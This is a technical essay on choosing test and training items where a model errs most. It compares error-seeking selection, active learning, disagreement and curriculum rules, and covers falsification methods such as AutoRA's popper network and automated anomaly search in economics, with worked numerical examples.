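# Choosing test and training items where a model is most wrong, and how this relates to active learning and curriculum design

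## The loop of choosing, testing and updating

Item selection is the problem of deciding which question to give a model next when there are too many to ask them all. Psychologists face it when they plan experiments, as do people who train AI models and people who build benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing those models. One appealing approach is to choose the question the current model will probably get most wrong, because a large error suggests that the model is missing something, and asking a question it already answers correctly seems like a waste of effort. Other approaches often select different questions.

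The choice of items matters because getting answers takes time and effort. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that a single answer in scientific work can take expert researchers weeks of lab time. In training, computation may be the scarce resource instead. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that training on web-scale data can take months, and that most of that time goes on examples the model has already learnt or never could learn.

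An item is one stimulus, question, image or experimental condition that can be given to a model or a person. AutoRA's *Experimentalist Overview*, part of the documentation for a software package that automates experiments, gives the example of two lines, 2.0 cm and 2.1 cm long, with the question of which is longer. The candidate pool is the set of items available for the next choice, and the target model is the model whose errors guide that choice. Loss measures how far the target model's answer is from the recorded answer, and a larger loss is worse. The crudest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the model gives probabilities, researchers often use the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, or the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer.

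The loop repeats four steps: scoring the candidates by some rule, choosing one or a batch, observing the answer, and updating the model or recording the result.

*AutoRA* (Musslick, Andrew and colleagues, 2024) divides an experiment this way. A component called the experimentalist picks the conditions, an experiment runner collects the observations, and a theorist fits a model to them. The running example studies how likely people are to detect a visual stimulus at different levels of brightness. The experimentalist picks some levels, the runner can set up a web experiment that shows participants the stimulus at those levels, and the theorist fits a law relating brightness to detection. That law can then inform the next choice of levels.

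In machine learning, the same cycle is called active learning. The system chooses which items people will label, so that it learns from fewer labels. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) describes the standard version, which starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. A model trains on the labelled set, a "query strategy" selects a batch from the pool, an "oracle" (usually a human expert) labels it, and the model trains again on the larger set.

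Benchmark builders may go through the loop only once. They run existing models on a set of labelled images, keep the images the models get wrong, and publish those as a hard test. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calls this kind of filter a failure screen. The builders update the test rather than the models.

### Known answers and unknown answers

If the items are already labelled, the model's loss on each one can be calculated directly. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a validation set of 50,000 images, so Guo could run 66 classifiers over the whole set and see which images all of them got wrong. AFLite, the algorithm in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), also works on existing datasets and removes items with accidental giveaways. Mindermann and colleagues filter during training. At each step they draw a large random batch, score every example in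 it, and update the model on the top scorers only. Scoring takes fairly little computation, since getting a model's answer takes at most a third of the computation needed to get the answer and work out how to adjust the model.

In a new experiment nobody knows the answer yet, so the loss has to be predicted. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) attach a small "loss prediction module" to the target model. The module trains on labelled items to predict the target model's loss from that model's internal features. For a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they began with 1,000 labelled images picked at random. In each round, they used the module to score 10,000 images drawn from the unlabelled pool, added the 1,000 with the highest predicted loss to the labelled set, and continued training. Yoo and Kweon contrast this with hard example mining,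 which also treats high-loss examples as the valuable ones but has their labels from the start. AutoRA's falsification method does something similar for experiments, using a small neural network to predict where the best current theory will fail.

Predicting a model's errors takes knowledge that the model lacks. Kossen and colleagues note that, before the label is known, the best available guide is the expected loss, which is the average loss over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. But those probabilities are what the target model was supposed to estimate. Using the target model's own estimates doesn't help much, because they always agree with its predictions. Kossen and colleagues therefore use a second model, a "surrogate", to estimate the probabilities, and find that it helps if the surrogate makes different mistakes from the target model.

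### Training and testing

If a chosen item is used for training, its answer changes the model, so the losses keep shifting. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) observe in *DEUP* that a large error on an item typically shrinks a great deal once that item joins the training set. Error predictions used to choose training items therefore go out of date with each round.

If the item is for testing, the model stays fixed and the answer goes into a score. Kossen and colleagues give reasons not to reuse active learning's selection rules here. Popular active-learning methods avoid items whose answers are mostly a matter of chance, since there is little to learn from them. Those items can be critical for estimating the model's average loss, because their losses are part of that average. Selection also does more harm in testing than in training. Someone who picks the items on which the model is least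 certain will tend to pick harder ones than average, and will overestimate the model's loss unless they correct for this.

An experiment is usually both things at once. The new observation tests the current theory, and then the theorist refits the theory to it.

### Noise and correctable error

Chance enters the loss in a way that a little algebra makes exact. Take a question with a yes/no outcome. Let q be the true probability of yes and m the probability that the target model gives to yes. With probability q the outcome is yes, and the squared error is (1 − m)². With probability 1 − q the outcome is no, and the squared error is m². The expected squared error is therefore

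q(1 − m)² + (1 − q)m² = q − 2qm + m² = q(1 − q) + (q − m)².

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible noise, which exists because the outcome itself varies. It doesn't contain m, so no model could remove it. The term (q − m)² is the correctable error, and it falls to zero when the model's probability equals the true one. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) works through the same quantities for medical forecasts, and *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) proves the formula for averages over a whole population. The loss splits the same way for numerical outcomes. Lahlou and colleagues give the expected squared error of a prediction f as σ² + (f − μ)², where μ and σ² are the outcome's mean and variance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for other losses, in which a model's expected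 score is the dispersion in the data plus the discrepancy between the model and the data.

Noise is often the larger part of the loss. A perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25 on a fair coin and 0.09 on an event with a 10% chance, while being off by 0.1 adds only 0.01. In one of Hoessly's simulations, where the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167 and forecasts that were off by up to 0.2 in either direction had 0.179. So somebody who sorts a pool of items by loss may largely be sorting it by noise.

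In Tasche's treatment, the "irreducible" noise term is the smallest error achievable with the available information, and better information can shrink it. For example, someone with a high-speed film of a coin leaving the thumb might predict the toss with better than 50% accuracy. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that how much of a model's uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the data are gathered.

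"Correctable" can also mislead, since this particular learner may never correct the error. Lahlou and colleagues separate error caused by limited data and computation from error caused by a model too restricted to match the truth. The demonstration in AutoRA's *Falsification Experimentalist* fits a straight line to a hundred points on a sine wave, and the line would stay straight however many points were added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty that more of the same data would remove and uncertainty that would remain.

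A more practical problem is that q can't be observed. As Hoessly notes, we can see whether a patient has the event, but not that patient's true risk. One recorded answer is therefore not enough to tell how much of the loss was noise.

### An invented example

In an invented example, we can set q ourselves. Suppose the candidate pool holds five yes/no items, and we have a second model trained differently from the target model.

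| Item | True probability of yes (q) | Target model (m) | Second model | Noise | Correctable error | Expected scored error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B, a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| D, wrong answer key | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Item D is unusual because it has a label error, meaning that its recorded answer is wrong. The correct answer is yes, and the target model gives yes a probability of 0.95, but the answer key lists no, so the scored error is 0.95², or about 0.90. The formula assumes that the recorded answer is correct, so the score alone makes D look like a serious model failure. The model could lower its loss on D only by moving toward the wrong answer.

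Error-seeking selection, which takes the item with the highest loss, picks D. This problem occurs in real data. In Guo's data, 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had wrong labels, against 11.1% of all images. If the answers were not yet recorded, a decent predictor of loss would more likely rank C first, because an isolated error in an answer key is hard to foresee from the item itself.

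Now suppose the chooser picks items by the target model's own uncertainty, the simplest stand-in for how informative an item is. The model gives 0.5 to both B and E, so they tie, even though the model could learn from the answer to E and one more coin flip would teach it nothing about the next. Uncertainty also fails to flag C, where the model is confident and wrong. The model's own estimate of its expected error on C is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but the true figure is 0.58. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn against this confusion of a model's uncertainty with its performance.

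If we choose items by how much the two models disagree, we pick C first, because their probabilities differ by 0.65. E is next, with a gap of 0.4. The gap is zero on B, where both models treat the coin flip as random, and on D, where both are right regardless of the answer listed in the key.

A rule aimed at learnable items of middling difficulty selects E. On average the target model gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.9 on A, 0.26 on C and 0.05 on D, so those items are too easy or too hard. B and E are both at 0.5. The second model does no better on B but gives the right answer to E a probability of 0.9, which is some evidence that E can be learnt. The requirement of middling difficulty excludes C. If one instead subtracted the second model's expected error from the target model's, C would score highest, with 0.49 against 0.24 for E. Mindermann and colleagues use a similar subtraction,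 but with a different loss and with a model trained on separate data as the second model.

A random draw would give each of the five items the same chance.

The choosing step can follow any of five rules. Error-seeking selection picks the item on which the target model's loss is highest, or will probably be highest. Active learning usually picks the most informative item, as measured by the model's uncertainty or in one of several other ways. A third rule picks the item on which rival models disagree most. A fourth, from curriculum design, picks items of middling difficulty. A curriculum is a rule for the order or frequency in which a learner sees training items of different difficulty. The fifth rule picks items at random, which requires no model.

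## Choosing the items a model is predicted to get most wrong

The argument for choosing items a model is predicted to get wrong is much older than machine learning. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher of science Karl Popper pointed out that no number of successful predictions can prove a general law, but a single failed one can contradict it. He concluded that scientists should try to refute their theories, and that a theory deserves credit only for surviving tests it could easily have failed. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo later made this idea more precise, calling it severe testing: data support a claim only if the test would very probably have exposed flaws in the claim if there were any.

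A hard test is better to run than an easy one whether the theory passes or fails, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a correct theory would pass either test 95% of the time, because measurements occasionally go wrong, while a flawed theory would pass the easy test 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time. A pass on the easy test is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely if the theory is correct as if it is flawed, which provides almost no evidence. A pass on the hard test is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely if the theory is correct. A failure on the hard test is 0.80/0.05, or 16, times as likely if the theory is flawed, compared with 0.10/0.05, or 2, times for the easy test.

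A failure also shows researchers where a theory needs work. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, adds that a good record on past experiments can make a theory look better than it is, because the items that experimenters chose may share some special structure.

All of this assumes that a correct theory would pass. A correct theory and a flawed one both predict a coin flip badly, so the result doesn't help choose between them. An item with high expected loss is therefore a severe test only if the loss comes from errors in the theory rather than from noise. Someone also has to guess in advance where the theory will fail, and the theory itself gives little help with that.

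### A network that predicts a theory's errors

AutoRA's falsification sampler implements Popper's advice almost literally, and AutoRA's source code calls the neural network that predicts the theory's errors the "popper network".

The sampler starts with a theory already fitted to past data. It computes the theory's error at every past condition, then trains the popper network to predict that error from the condition, by default for 1,000 rounds. Finally, it uses the network to predict the error at each candidate condition and returns as many conditions as the experimenter wants, starting with the highest predicted error. Training the network requires the theory's errors on past conditions, but not its equations.

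AutoRA's worked example uses the straight line fitted to a sine curve. The past data are 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 2π (about 6.283), and the least-squares line through them is roughly y = 0.926 − 0.295x. The candidate pool has 14 values, from 0 to 6.5 in steps of 0.5. AutoRA's *Experimentalist Tutorial* runs the same example with a different random start for the network. The table compares both runs with the line's actual error, assuming that the sine curve continues past 2π.

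| Candidate | Sine curve | Fitted line | Squared error | Score, documentation | Score, tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.22 | −0.99 | 1.45 | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| 4.5 | −0.98 | −0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 6 | −0.28 | −0.84 | 0.32 | not in the top four | 0.18 |

A score of 2.68 means that the predicted loss is 2.68 standard deviations above the average for the 14 candidates. Because the scores are relative, some candidate will always have the highest score, even if the theory is nearly perfect, so a high score is not evidence that the theory is bad. The network correctly identifies the two candidates with the largest errors in both runs. The next three candidates have almost the same true error, and their order changes with the random start.

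The top pick, 6.5, lies outside the range of the past data. The network's training data included no errors from beyond 2π, so its prediction there extrapolates from the rising errors just below 2π. The extrapolation happens to be right here, because the sine curve rises while the line keeps falling. But if the real curve had bent down to meet the line after 2π, the network would have had the same training data and given 6.5 the same score. In a real experiment, a value outside the past range might also be meaningless or impossible to present. AutoRA's sampler scores whatever candidates it receives, so it is up to the experimenter to leave such values out of the pool.

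AutoRA also has a "pooler", which searches a continuous range instead of a list. It starts at a past condition, favoring those where the theory did badly, and moves in small steps in the direction that raises the predicted loss. After each step, it clips the value to the allowed range. The search can easily end up at the edge of that range, because predicted errors are often largest there, and an experimenter may not want to devote a whole study to the most extreme stimuli.

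The limit_repulsion option pushes the search away from the edges. At each step, the pooler adds a push of r/d² away from each edge, where d is the distance to that edge and r is a value set by the experimenter. In AutoRA's example, with r = 0.01, three of the four picks are close to 2.17, but the other is still 2π. The source code suggests that this happens because a point on an edge gets a push of up to 0.01/(10⁻⁸)², or 10¹⁴, which sends it far past the opposite edge. Clipping then moves the point back to that opposite edge, and the next push sends it the other way. The other three picks may also be slightly off, since the line's largest error in the interior is at about 1.87.

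The tutorial's other example shows two more weaknesses. The data form two overlapping clusters of points on a line, and the theory predicts which cluster a point belongs to. From 71 candidates between −1 and 6, the sampler picks ten, all between 2.2 and 3.3. Conditions this close together are mostly redundant. They also lie where the clusters overlap, so even the correct theory would often be wrong there. The popper network doesn't separate these unavoidable errors from the theory's own mistakes, because it learns the total loss.

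Liang describes a way of checking beforehand whether a theory has much correctable error at all. The measure, which Fudenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022, is called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error).

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. When many people have answered each item, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that stores the best single prediction for each item. A theory with completeness near 1 can barely be improved using the same inputs, even if its remaining errors look large. Researchers would then do better to measure something new, such as participants' ages or how the experimenter worded the question. If completeness is low, searching for the theory's failures can find errors that a better theory could avoid with the same inputs.

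### Games that a theory predicts badly

Fudenberg and Liang (2019) gave the method a harder test than a sine curve in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, which studied what people do the first time they play a simple game. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and the payoffs depend on both choices. The "level-1" theory predicts that a player will take the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent were choosing at random. It correctly predicted the most common choice in 62 of 86 games (72%) from earlier laboratory studies. Random guessing gets a third of them right, so the theory's completeness was 58%, taking perfect prediction as the best achievable.

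One of the wrong predictions shows what the theory lacked. The first action had a payoff of 47, 51 or 28, depending on the opponent's choice, and the third had a payoff of 43, 91 or 11. The third action had the highest average payoff, about 48.3 compared with 42 for the first, so level-1 predicted that players would choose it. But 51% chose the first action and 30% chose the third.

Fudenberg and Liang found nine games like this, where level-1 was wrong but a decision tree (a machine-learned chain of yes/no questions about each action) was right. In all nine, players favoured an action with a similar average payoff to the one level-1 predicted, but less variation. They therefore proposed a new theory, level-1(α), which replaces each payoff u with u^α. This shrinks large payoffs relative to small ones when α is below 1. With α = 0.4, the first action in the game above has the highest average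 transformed payoff.

To test the theory on new games, Fudenberg and Liang began with randomly drawn payoffs. Level-1(α) predicted the most common choice 89% of the time, even better than in the laboratory games, partly because random payoffs tend to produce simple games in which one action is often clearly worse than another. Testing more random games would eventually have revealed some failures, but slowly.

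So they looked instead for games that level-1(α) would predict poorly. They trained a rule to predict, from the payoffs alone, how often people would make the level-1(α) choice. Then they generated games at random and kept the first 200 in which the predicted frequency was at most 50%. Forty people played each game online, and level-1(α) predicted their choices poorly, as intended.

More importantly, the failures had a pattern. A decision tree trained on the new games predicted them much better than level-1(α) did, which could not have happened if people had been choosing at random. The best tree was too complicated to interpret, but a version with only two questions mostly agreed with the Pareto-dominant Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither player would gain by switching alone and which gives both players a higher payoff than any other such pair. Fudenberg and Liang then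 built a hybrid that predicts whether level-1(α) or this equilibrium will do better on a given game and uses that one, and it predicted better than either theory across all the games together.

This seems to me-too simple a success to generalise from, but it does answer part of the worry about noise.

The cutoff also helped because Fudenberg and Liang kept every game below 50%, instead of only the worst ones, which gave them a varied set. In AutoRA's cluster example, the ten picks were nearly identical.

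### Counterexamples that no version of a theory can fit

Fudenberg and Liang's search was specific to one theory of games. A more general method starts from the most famous constructed counterexample in economics, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Allais's target was expected utility theory, which holds that people attach a utility u to each amount of money and choose the gamble with the highest average utility. The counterexample consists of two menus:

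- Menu A offers $1 million for certain, or else an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Menu B offers an 11% chance of $1 million, or else a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million from menu A and the chance of $5 million from menu B. Setting u(0) = 0 for convenience, the choice from menu A implies

u(1m) > 0.89u(1m) + 0.10u(5m), and so 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m).

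The choice from menu B implies 0.10u(5m) > 0.11u(1m), which is the opposite. No utility function is consistent with both choices, although each choice alone is consistent with some utility function.

Allais came up with the menus by intuition, and experiments later confirmed it. Further counterexamples eventually led to cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, set out to automate what Allais did by intuition. They train a machine-learning model on people's choices, then search for small sets of items on which the theory can't reproduce the model's predictions. They call such a set an anomaly if it is minimal, meaning that if any one item were removed, the theory could explain the rest.

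To do this for any theory, Mullainathan and Rambachan represent a theory as a set of allowable functions, each of which gives a prediction for every possible item. Expected utility theory, for example, has one allowable function for each possible utility function. AutoRA tests one fitted line with its slope already fixed. Mullainathan and Rambachan's search is harder because they refit the theory to whatever items the search finds, and count a failure only if every allowable function fails.

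They describe the search as a game between two players. The falsifier picks n items, x₁ to xₙ, to make the theory's loss as large as possible. The theory then picks the allowable function f that makes the loss as small as possible. If p(x) is the machine-learning model's prediction for item x and F is the set of allowable functions, the value of the game is

max over x₁, …, xₙ of [ min over f in F of (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), p(xᵢ)) ].

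A value above zero means the falsifier has found items that no version of the theory can fit. The search starts with single items and moves to pairs and larger sets only if the smaller ones give zero, so the first set it finds is minimal. For the Allais menus, each menu alone gives zero and the pair gives a positive value.

AutoRA's network predicts the theory's error against the recorded outcomes, which is the noise plus the correctable error. Mullainathan and Rambachan instead compare the theory with p(x), an estimate of the true choice rate, so the noise term drops out, leaving only the correctable error. A menu on which people split 50/50 no longer looks like a failure if the theory also predicts 50/50. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, give this as a reason for scoring items by a model's predictions instead of by raw outcomes.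 They add that a model can score items that nobody has ever tried. This approach requires p(x) to be a good estimate.

Solving the game exactly is usually too hard, so Mullainathan and Rambachan use a method called gradient descent ascent. It starts with randomly chosen menus and fits the utility function to explain the predicted choices as well as possible. It then changes the menus' payoffs and probabilities slightly, in the direction that most increases the remaining loss, and repeats both steps. The process settles where small changes no longer help, which may not be the worst case overall, so they run it from thousands of starting points. The search only covers utility functions of a certain form, so they also check every result against all increasing utility functions and discard any result that one of these functions could explain.

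Their other procedure, example morphing, uses the fact that different items are often equivalent under a theory. For example, a coin flip might decide whether you play the gamble you chose from a menu of two or a third gamble that is the same either way. Under expected utility theory, adding the coin flip should not change your choice, because the third gamble adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options. Morphing starts from one menu and finds the small change that would most alter the model's predicted choice. It then removes any part of that change that would alter the prediction of an allowable function, and takes a step in the remaining direction. The theory's prediction stays the same while the predicted human choice changes. If the predicted choice flips, the starting and final menus form an anomaly, as the Allais menus do.

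Mullainathan and Rambachan first tried both procedures on simulated people who follow a version of prospect theory, because economists already know much about how such people depart from expected utility. The procedures found 309 anomalies among menus of gambles with two possible payoffs. Some belonged to a family that includes the common ratio effect, another of Allais's discoveries, in which people change their choice when the chances of winning each gamble fall by the same proportion. Others were of kinds that Mullainathan and Rambachan had not seen in the literature.

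One of the new kinds is easy to follow:

| | Gamble 0 | Gamble 1 | Simulated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 | $7.17 for certain | Gamble 1 |
| Menu B | 49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98 | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 | Gamble 0 |

From menu A to menu B, gamble 0 gets worse and gamble 1 gets better, yet the simulated person switches from gamble 1 to gamble 0. No increasing utility function can produce this switch. It happens because of how the person weights probabilities. In menu B, the 45% and 55% chances in gamble 1 get weights of about 0.41 and 0.44, which add up to less than 1. The person therefore values gamble 1 at about $6.41, less than the certain $7.17 in menu A, even though gamble 1 always pays at least $7.17. The person values gamble 0 at about $6.61 and so chooses it.

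### From predicted anomalies to real choices

To study real behaviour, Mullainathan and Rambachan used Choices13K, a public dataset of more than a million decisions by 14,711 online workers. They kept 9,831 menus, trained a small neural network on 8,831 of them to predict the share of people choosing each gamble, and tested it on the other 1,000. Its mean squared error on the test menus was about 0.014, clearly lower than that of expected utility theory.

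Running the two procedures against this network produced 881 anomalies for gambles with two payoffs and 1,982 for gambles with three. Most are not very interesting, because in 753 of the 881 and 1,634 of the 1,982 the network predicted that people would choose a gamble that was worse in every respect. People do choose such a gamble on 14% of the menus in Choices13K, so the network had learned a real pattern in the data, but a search for the largest failures can return mostly one kind of failure. The remaining 128 two-payoff anomalies included 36 from the family of the common ratio effect and 92 of the new kinds. Among the three-payoff anomalies, Mullainathan and Rambachan picked out another 128 in which the predicted choice moves the wrong way as the gambles change.

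The researchers sorted all of these into categories themselves. Liang regards this as the main unsolved part of the method, because the algorithms can find where a theory fails, but researchers still have to group the failures and work out why they happen.

Mullainathan and Rambachan then tested 60 of the anomalies, 30 with two payoffs and 30 with three, on about 1,050 new participants. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, covering both menus of 15 anomalies. Participants who passed the attention checks could win the payout of a gamble they had chosen.

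For anomalies in the common ratio effect family, 11.4% of responses violated expected utility theory. The rate was 8.5% for the new kind of anomaly in the table above and 7.2% for the three-payoff anomalies. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the rate was reliably above zero for 26 of the 30 two-payoff anomalies and 22 of the 30 three-payoff ones.

These rates can be low even if the network's predictions are right, because it predicted the majority choice on each menu separately. If 55% of people choose gamble 1 from menu A and 55% choose gamble 0 from menu B, as few as 10% may make both choices. The well-known anomalies also have low rates. Mullainathan and Rambachan cite a review of experiments with real payments in which 16% of responses showed the Allais paradox, and other studies that found 15.6% for the common ratio effect and 8.3% for a related effect involving certainty.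 The rates for the new anomalies are similar, though towards the low end of this range.

But a rate above zero is a weak standard, because people make mistakes. Suppose everyone follows expected utility theory but picks the wrong gamble 8% of the time. Someone who should choose gamble 1 from both menus will choose gamble 1 from menu A and gamble 0 from menu B with probability 0.92 × 0.08, or about 7.4%. The three-payoff anomalies have roughly this rate.

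Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated how often people would have to make mistakes for error alone to explain each anomaly. The median error rate ranged from 4.5% to 13.7% depending on the category, and a few anomalies would require a rate of nearly 20%. Carelessness could plausibly explain a fair number of the new anomalies, but it is a less convincing explanation for the strongest ones. The classic anomalies are open to the same explanation. In the study that found the common ratio effect in 15.6% of responses, 12.9% showed the reverse pattern, roughly what one would expect if much of the inconsistency were noise.

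### When the predictor is wrong

All these methods rely on a predictive model that may itself be wrong. A large gap between the theory and the predictor can mean that either one has failed. Searching for the largest gap makes this problem worse, because it tends to select places where the predictor is badly off. Mullainathan and Rambachan prove that the value of their game differs from its true value by at most the optimisation error plus a multiple of the predictor's largest error anywhere, rather than its average error.

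Average accuracy on held-back menus therefore gives limited reassurance. An average squared error of 0.014 means that the network's predicted shares are typically off by around 12 percentage points, partly because the observed shares are noisy. The search counts a predicted share of 52% as a majority, although the real share could easily be below half. The search also changes the menus step by step, so it may end up with menus unlike any the network saw in training, much as AutoRA's sampler ended up at 6.5.

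I think testing the items on people answers the charge of false alarms. The predictor only decides which questions to ask, so if it is wrong, the experimenter wastes the effort of asking them. Fudenberg and Liang's 200 games and Mullainathan and Rambachan's 60 anomalies were both tested this way, and in both cases the theory failed on the new data.

Mullainathan and Rambachan compared their anomalies with famous ones, not with randomly drawn pairs of menus, so the comparison does not show how much the search added.

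Fresh data also can't fix an unfair test. *Let the Abyss Stare Back* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system for automated research. One part of the system proposes a change to a piece of software, and another builds test environments meant to break it. The system accepts the change only if these attempts fail. Each environment must meet conditions, fixed in advance, about what may vary and what must stay the same, because any change would fail if the tester were free to damage the input. In a search for a better loss function for training image classifiers, the system rejected candidates that ordinary validation would have accepted and ended with one that beat the standard loss on several benchmarks, including ImageNet.

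Collecting data on the chosen items does not reveal failures that the predictor misses. If the network in Mullainathan and Rambachan's study makes the same mistake as expected utility theory on some menus, the search will skip those menus, and nobody will run the experiment that would expose the mistake. AutoRA's popper network has a simpler form of this limitation. It learns only from conditions that somebody has already tested, so it may miss a theory's worst failure if the theory's past errors don't point to it.

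## Active learning and the choice of the most informative item

A large error shows where a model is bad, but learning the answer to a different item might improve the model more. If an item resembles nothing else in the pool, correcting a large error on it fixes only that item. Correcting a smaller error on a common type of item could help far more, because the correction would carry over to every other item of that type. Active learning researchers therefore try to estimate how much an answer would improve the model. The more direct estimates usually take more computation.

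### Asking where the model is unsure

Uncertainty sampling, the rule that needs the least computation, picks the items on which the model is least sure of its answer. For yes/no items, it picks the one with the smallest |p − 0.5|, where p is the model's probability of yes.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used this rule to sort newswire headlines into rare categories. If 1 headline in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing no examples of it. Lewis and Gale started with three examples of each category. In each round they fitted a classifier to the headlines labelled so far, then looked up the labels of the two headlines it scored closest above 0.5 and the two closest below. On this kind of problem, where random sampling does worst, the method cut the number of labels needed for a given level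 of performance by 500-fold in the best case.

Lewis and Gale compare uncertainty sampling to training on the items a classifier gets wrong, except that without labels the classifier must predict which items those are. The connection is exact for yes/no items. If the model's probability p were right, its expected squared error would be p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where the model is most uncertain. Uncertainty sampling therefore selects the items with the largest error as predicted by the model itself.

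This is why it misses confident mistakes, such as the one on item C in the invented five-item example. More labels won't necessarily help. The lecture slides *active learning* describe a pool in which always asking about the item closest to the classifier's boundary leads to a 5% error rate, even with infinitely many labels, when 2.5% is achievable.

### Ruling out possible models

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, started from the set of all models that fit the answers so far, called the version space. Any new question divides this set into models that predict yes, with volume V₊, and models that predict no, with volume V₋. The answer rules out one of the two parts. If V is the total volume and all the models in it are equally likely, the expected information from the answer is

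−(V₊/V) log₂(V₊/V) − (V₋/V) log₂(V₋/V).

The expected information from a yes/no label is at most 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit when the item splits the version space (the set of models consistent with the labels so far) into two parts of equal volume. These volumes are usually too hard to calculate, so Seung and colleagues draw a committee of models at random from the version space and ask for the label of an item on which half the committee predicts yes and half predicts no.

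A simple example is a guessing game in which the learner looks for a number between 0 and 1 and hears whether each guess is too high or too low. Guessing the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it every time, so ten guesses leave an interval of 1/1,024. Ten random guesses leave one of about 1/6 on average, because more and more of them fall outside the interval and reveal nothing. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved more generally that, with a committee of two, prediction error falls exponentially with the number of questions if each question brings at least a fixed amount of information.

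These results assume that the answers contain no noise and that one of the models is exactly right. A single wrong label permanently removes the true model from the version space. Finding good questions also takes longer as the learner improves, because the committee members come to agree on nearly every item.

### Reducing error on other items

Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, chose items by their effect on the model's predictions elsewhere. They split the correctable error, averaged over possible training sets, into two parts:

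average correctable error = bias² + variance.

The variance is how much the prediction would change if the learner had seen a different training set. The bias is the gap between the average prediction across such training sets and the truth. Cohn and colleagues assume the bias is small and pick the item whose answer would leave the lowest average variance across a set of reference items, drawn from the inputs the model will handle. They list asking about places "where we perform poorly" as a separate rule of thumb.

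An item can score well under this rule even if the model's error on it is small. The assumption about bias matters, though. When AutoRA fits a straight line to a sine wave, almost all of the error is bias, so reducing the variance would make the line more stable but still a bad fit.

Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning Through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, went straight for the error. Their rule picks the item x that minimises

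Σ p(y|x) × (estimated future error after training on x with answer y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. In its plainest form, this means adding each candidate to the training set with each possible answer, retraining the model, and estimating the error of the result. With 10,000 candidates and two possible answers, that would be 20,000 retrainings to choose one item. Roy and McCallum made the calculation feasible by sampling. On two real datasets, their method sometimes reached high accuracy with a quarter of the labels that competing methods needed. It still relies on the model's own probabilities, both to weight the answers and to estimate the future error, so a confidently wrong model can misjudge what an answer is worth.

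### Expected information gain

A more general approach comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley considered experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The experimenter begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis θ. The entropy of those probabilities measures the uncertainty:

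H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an item x is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy, averaged over the possible answers:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y|x) H(θ | x, y).

Suppose two theories of forgetting are equally likely, and an experimenter can test recall at only one delay. Under the first theory, forgetting levels off, and under the second, it continues. Both predict that a person will recall a word 50% of the time after 10 seconds. After 60 seconds, the first predicts 45% and the second 5%.

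At 10 seconds the theories make the same prediction, so the answer leaves both at a probability of 50% and the gain is 0.

At 60 seconds, the overall chance of recall is 25%. If the person recalls the word, the probability of the first theory rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the person forgets it, the probability of the first theory falls to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.95), or about 0.37, and the entropy is 0.95 bits. The expected entropy is 0.25 × 0.47 + 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.83 bits, so the expected gain is 0.17 bits.

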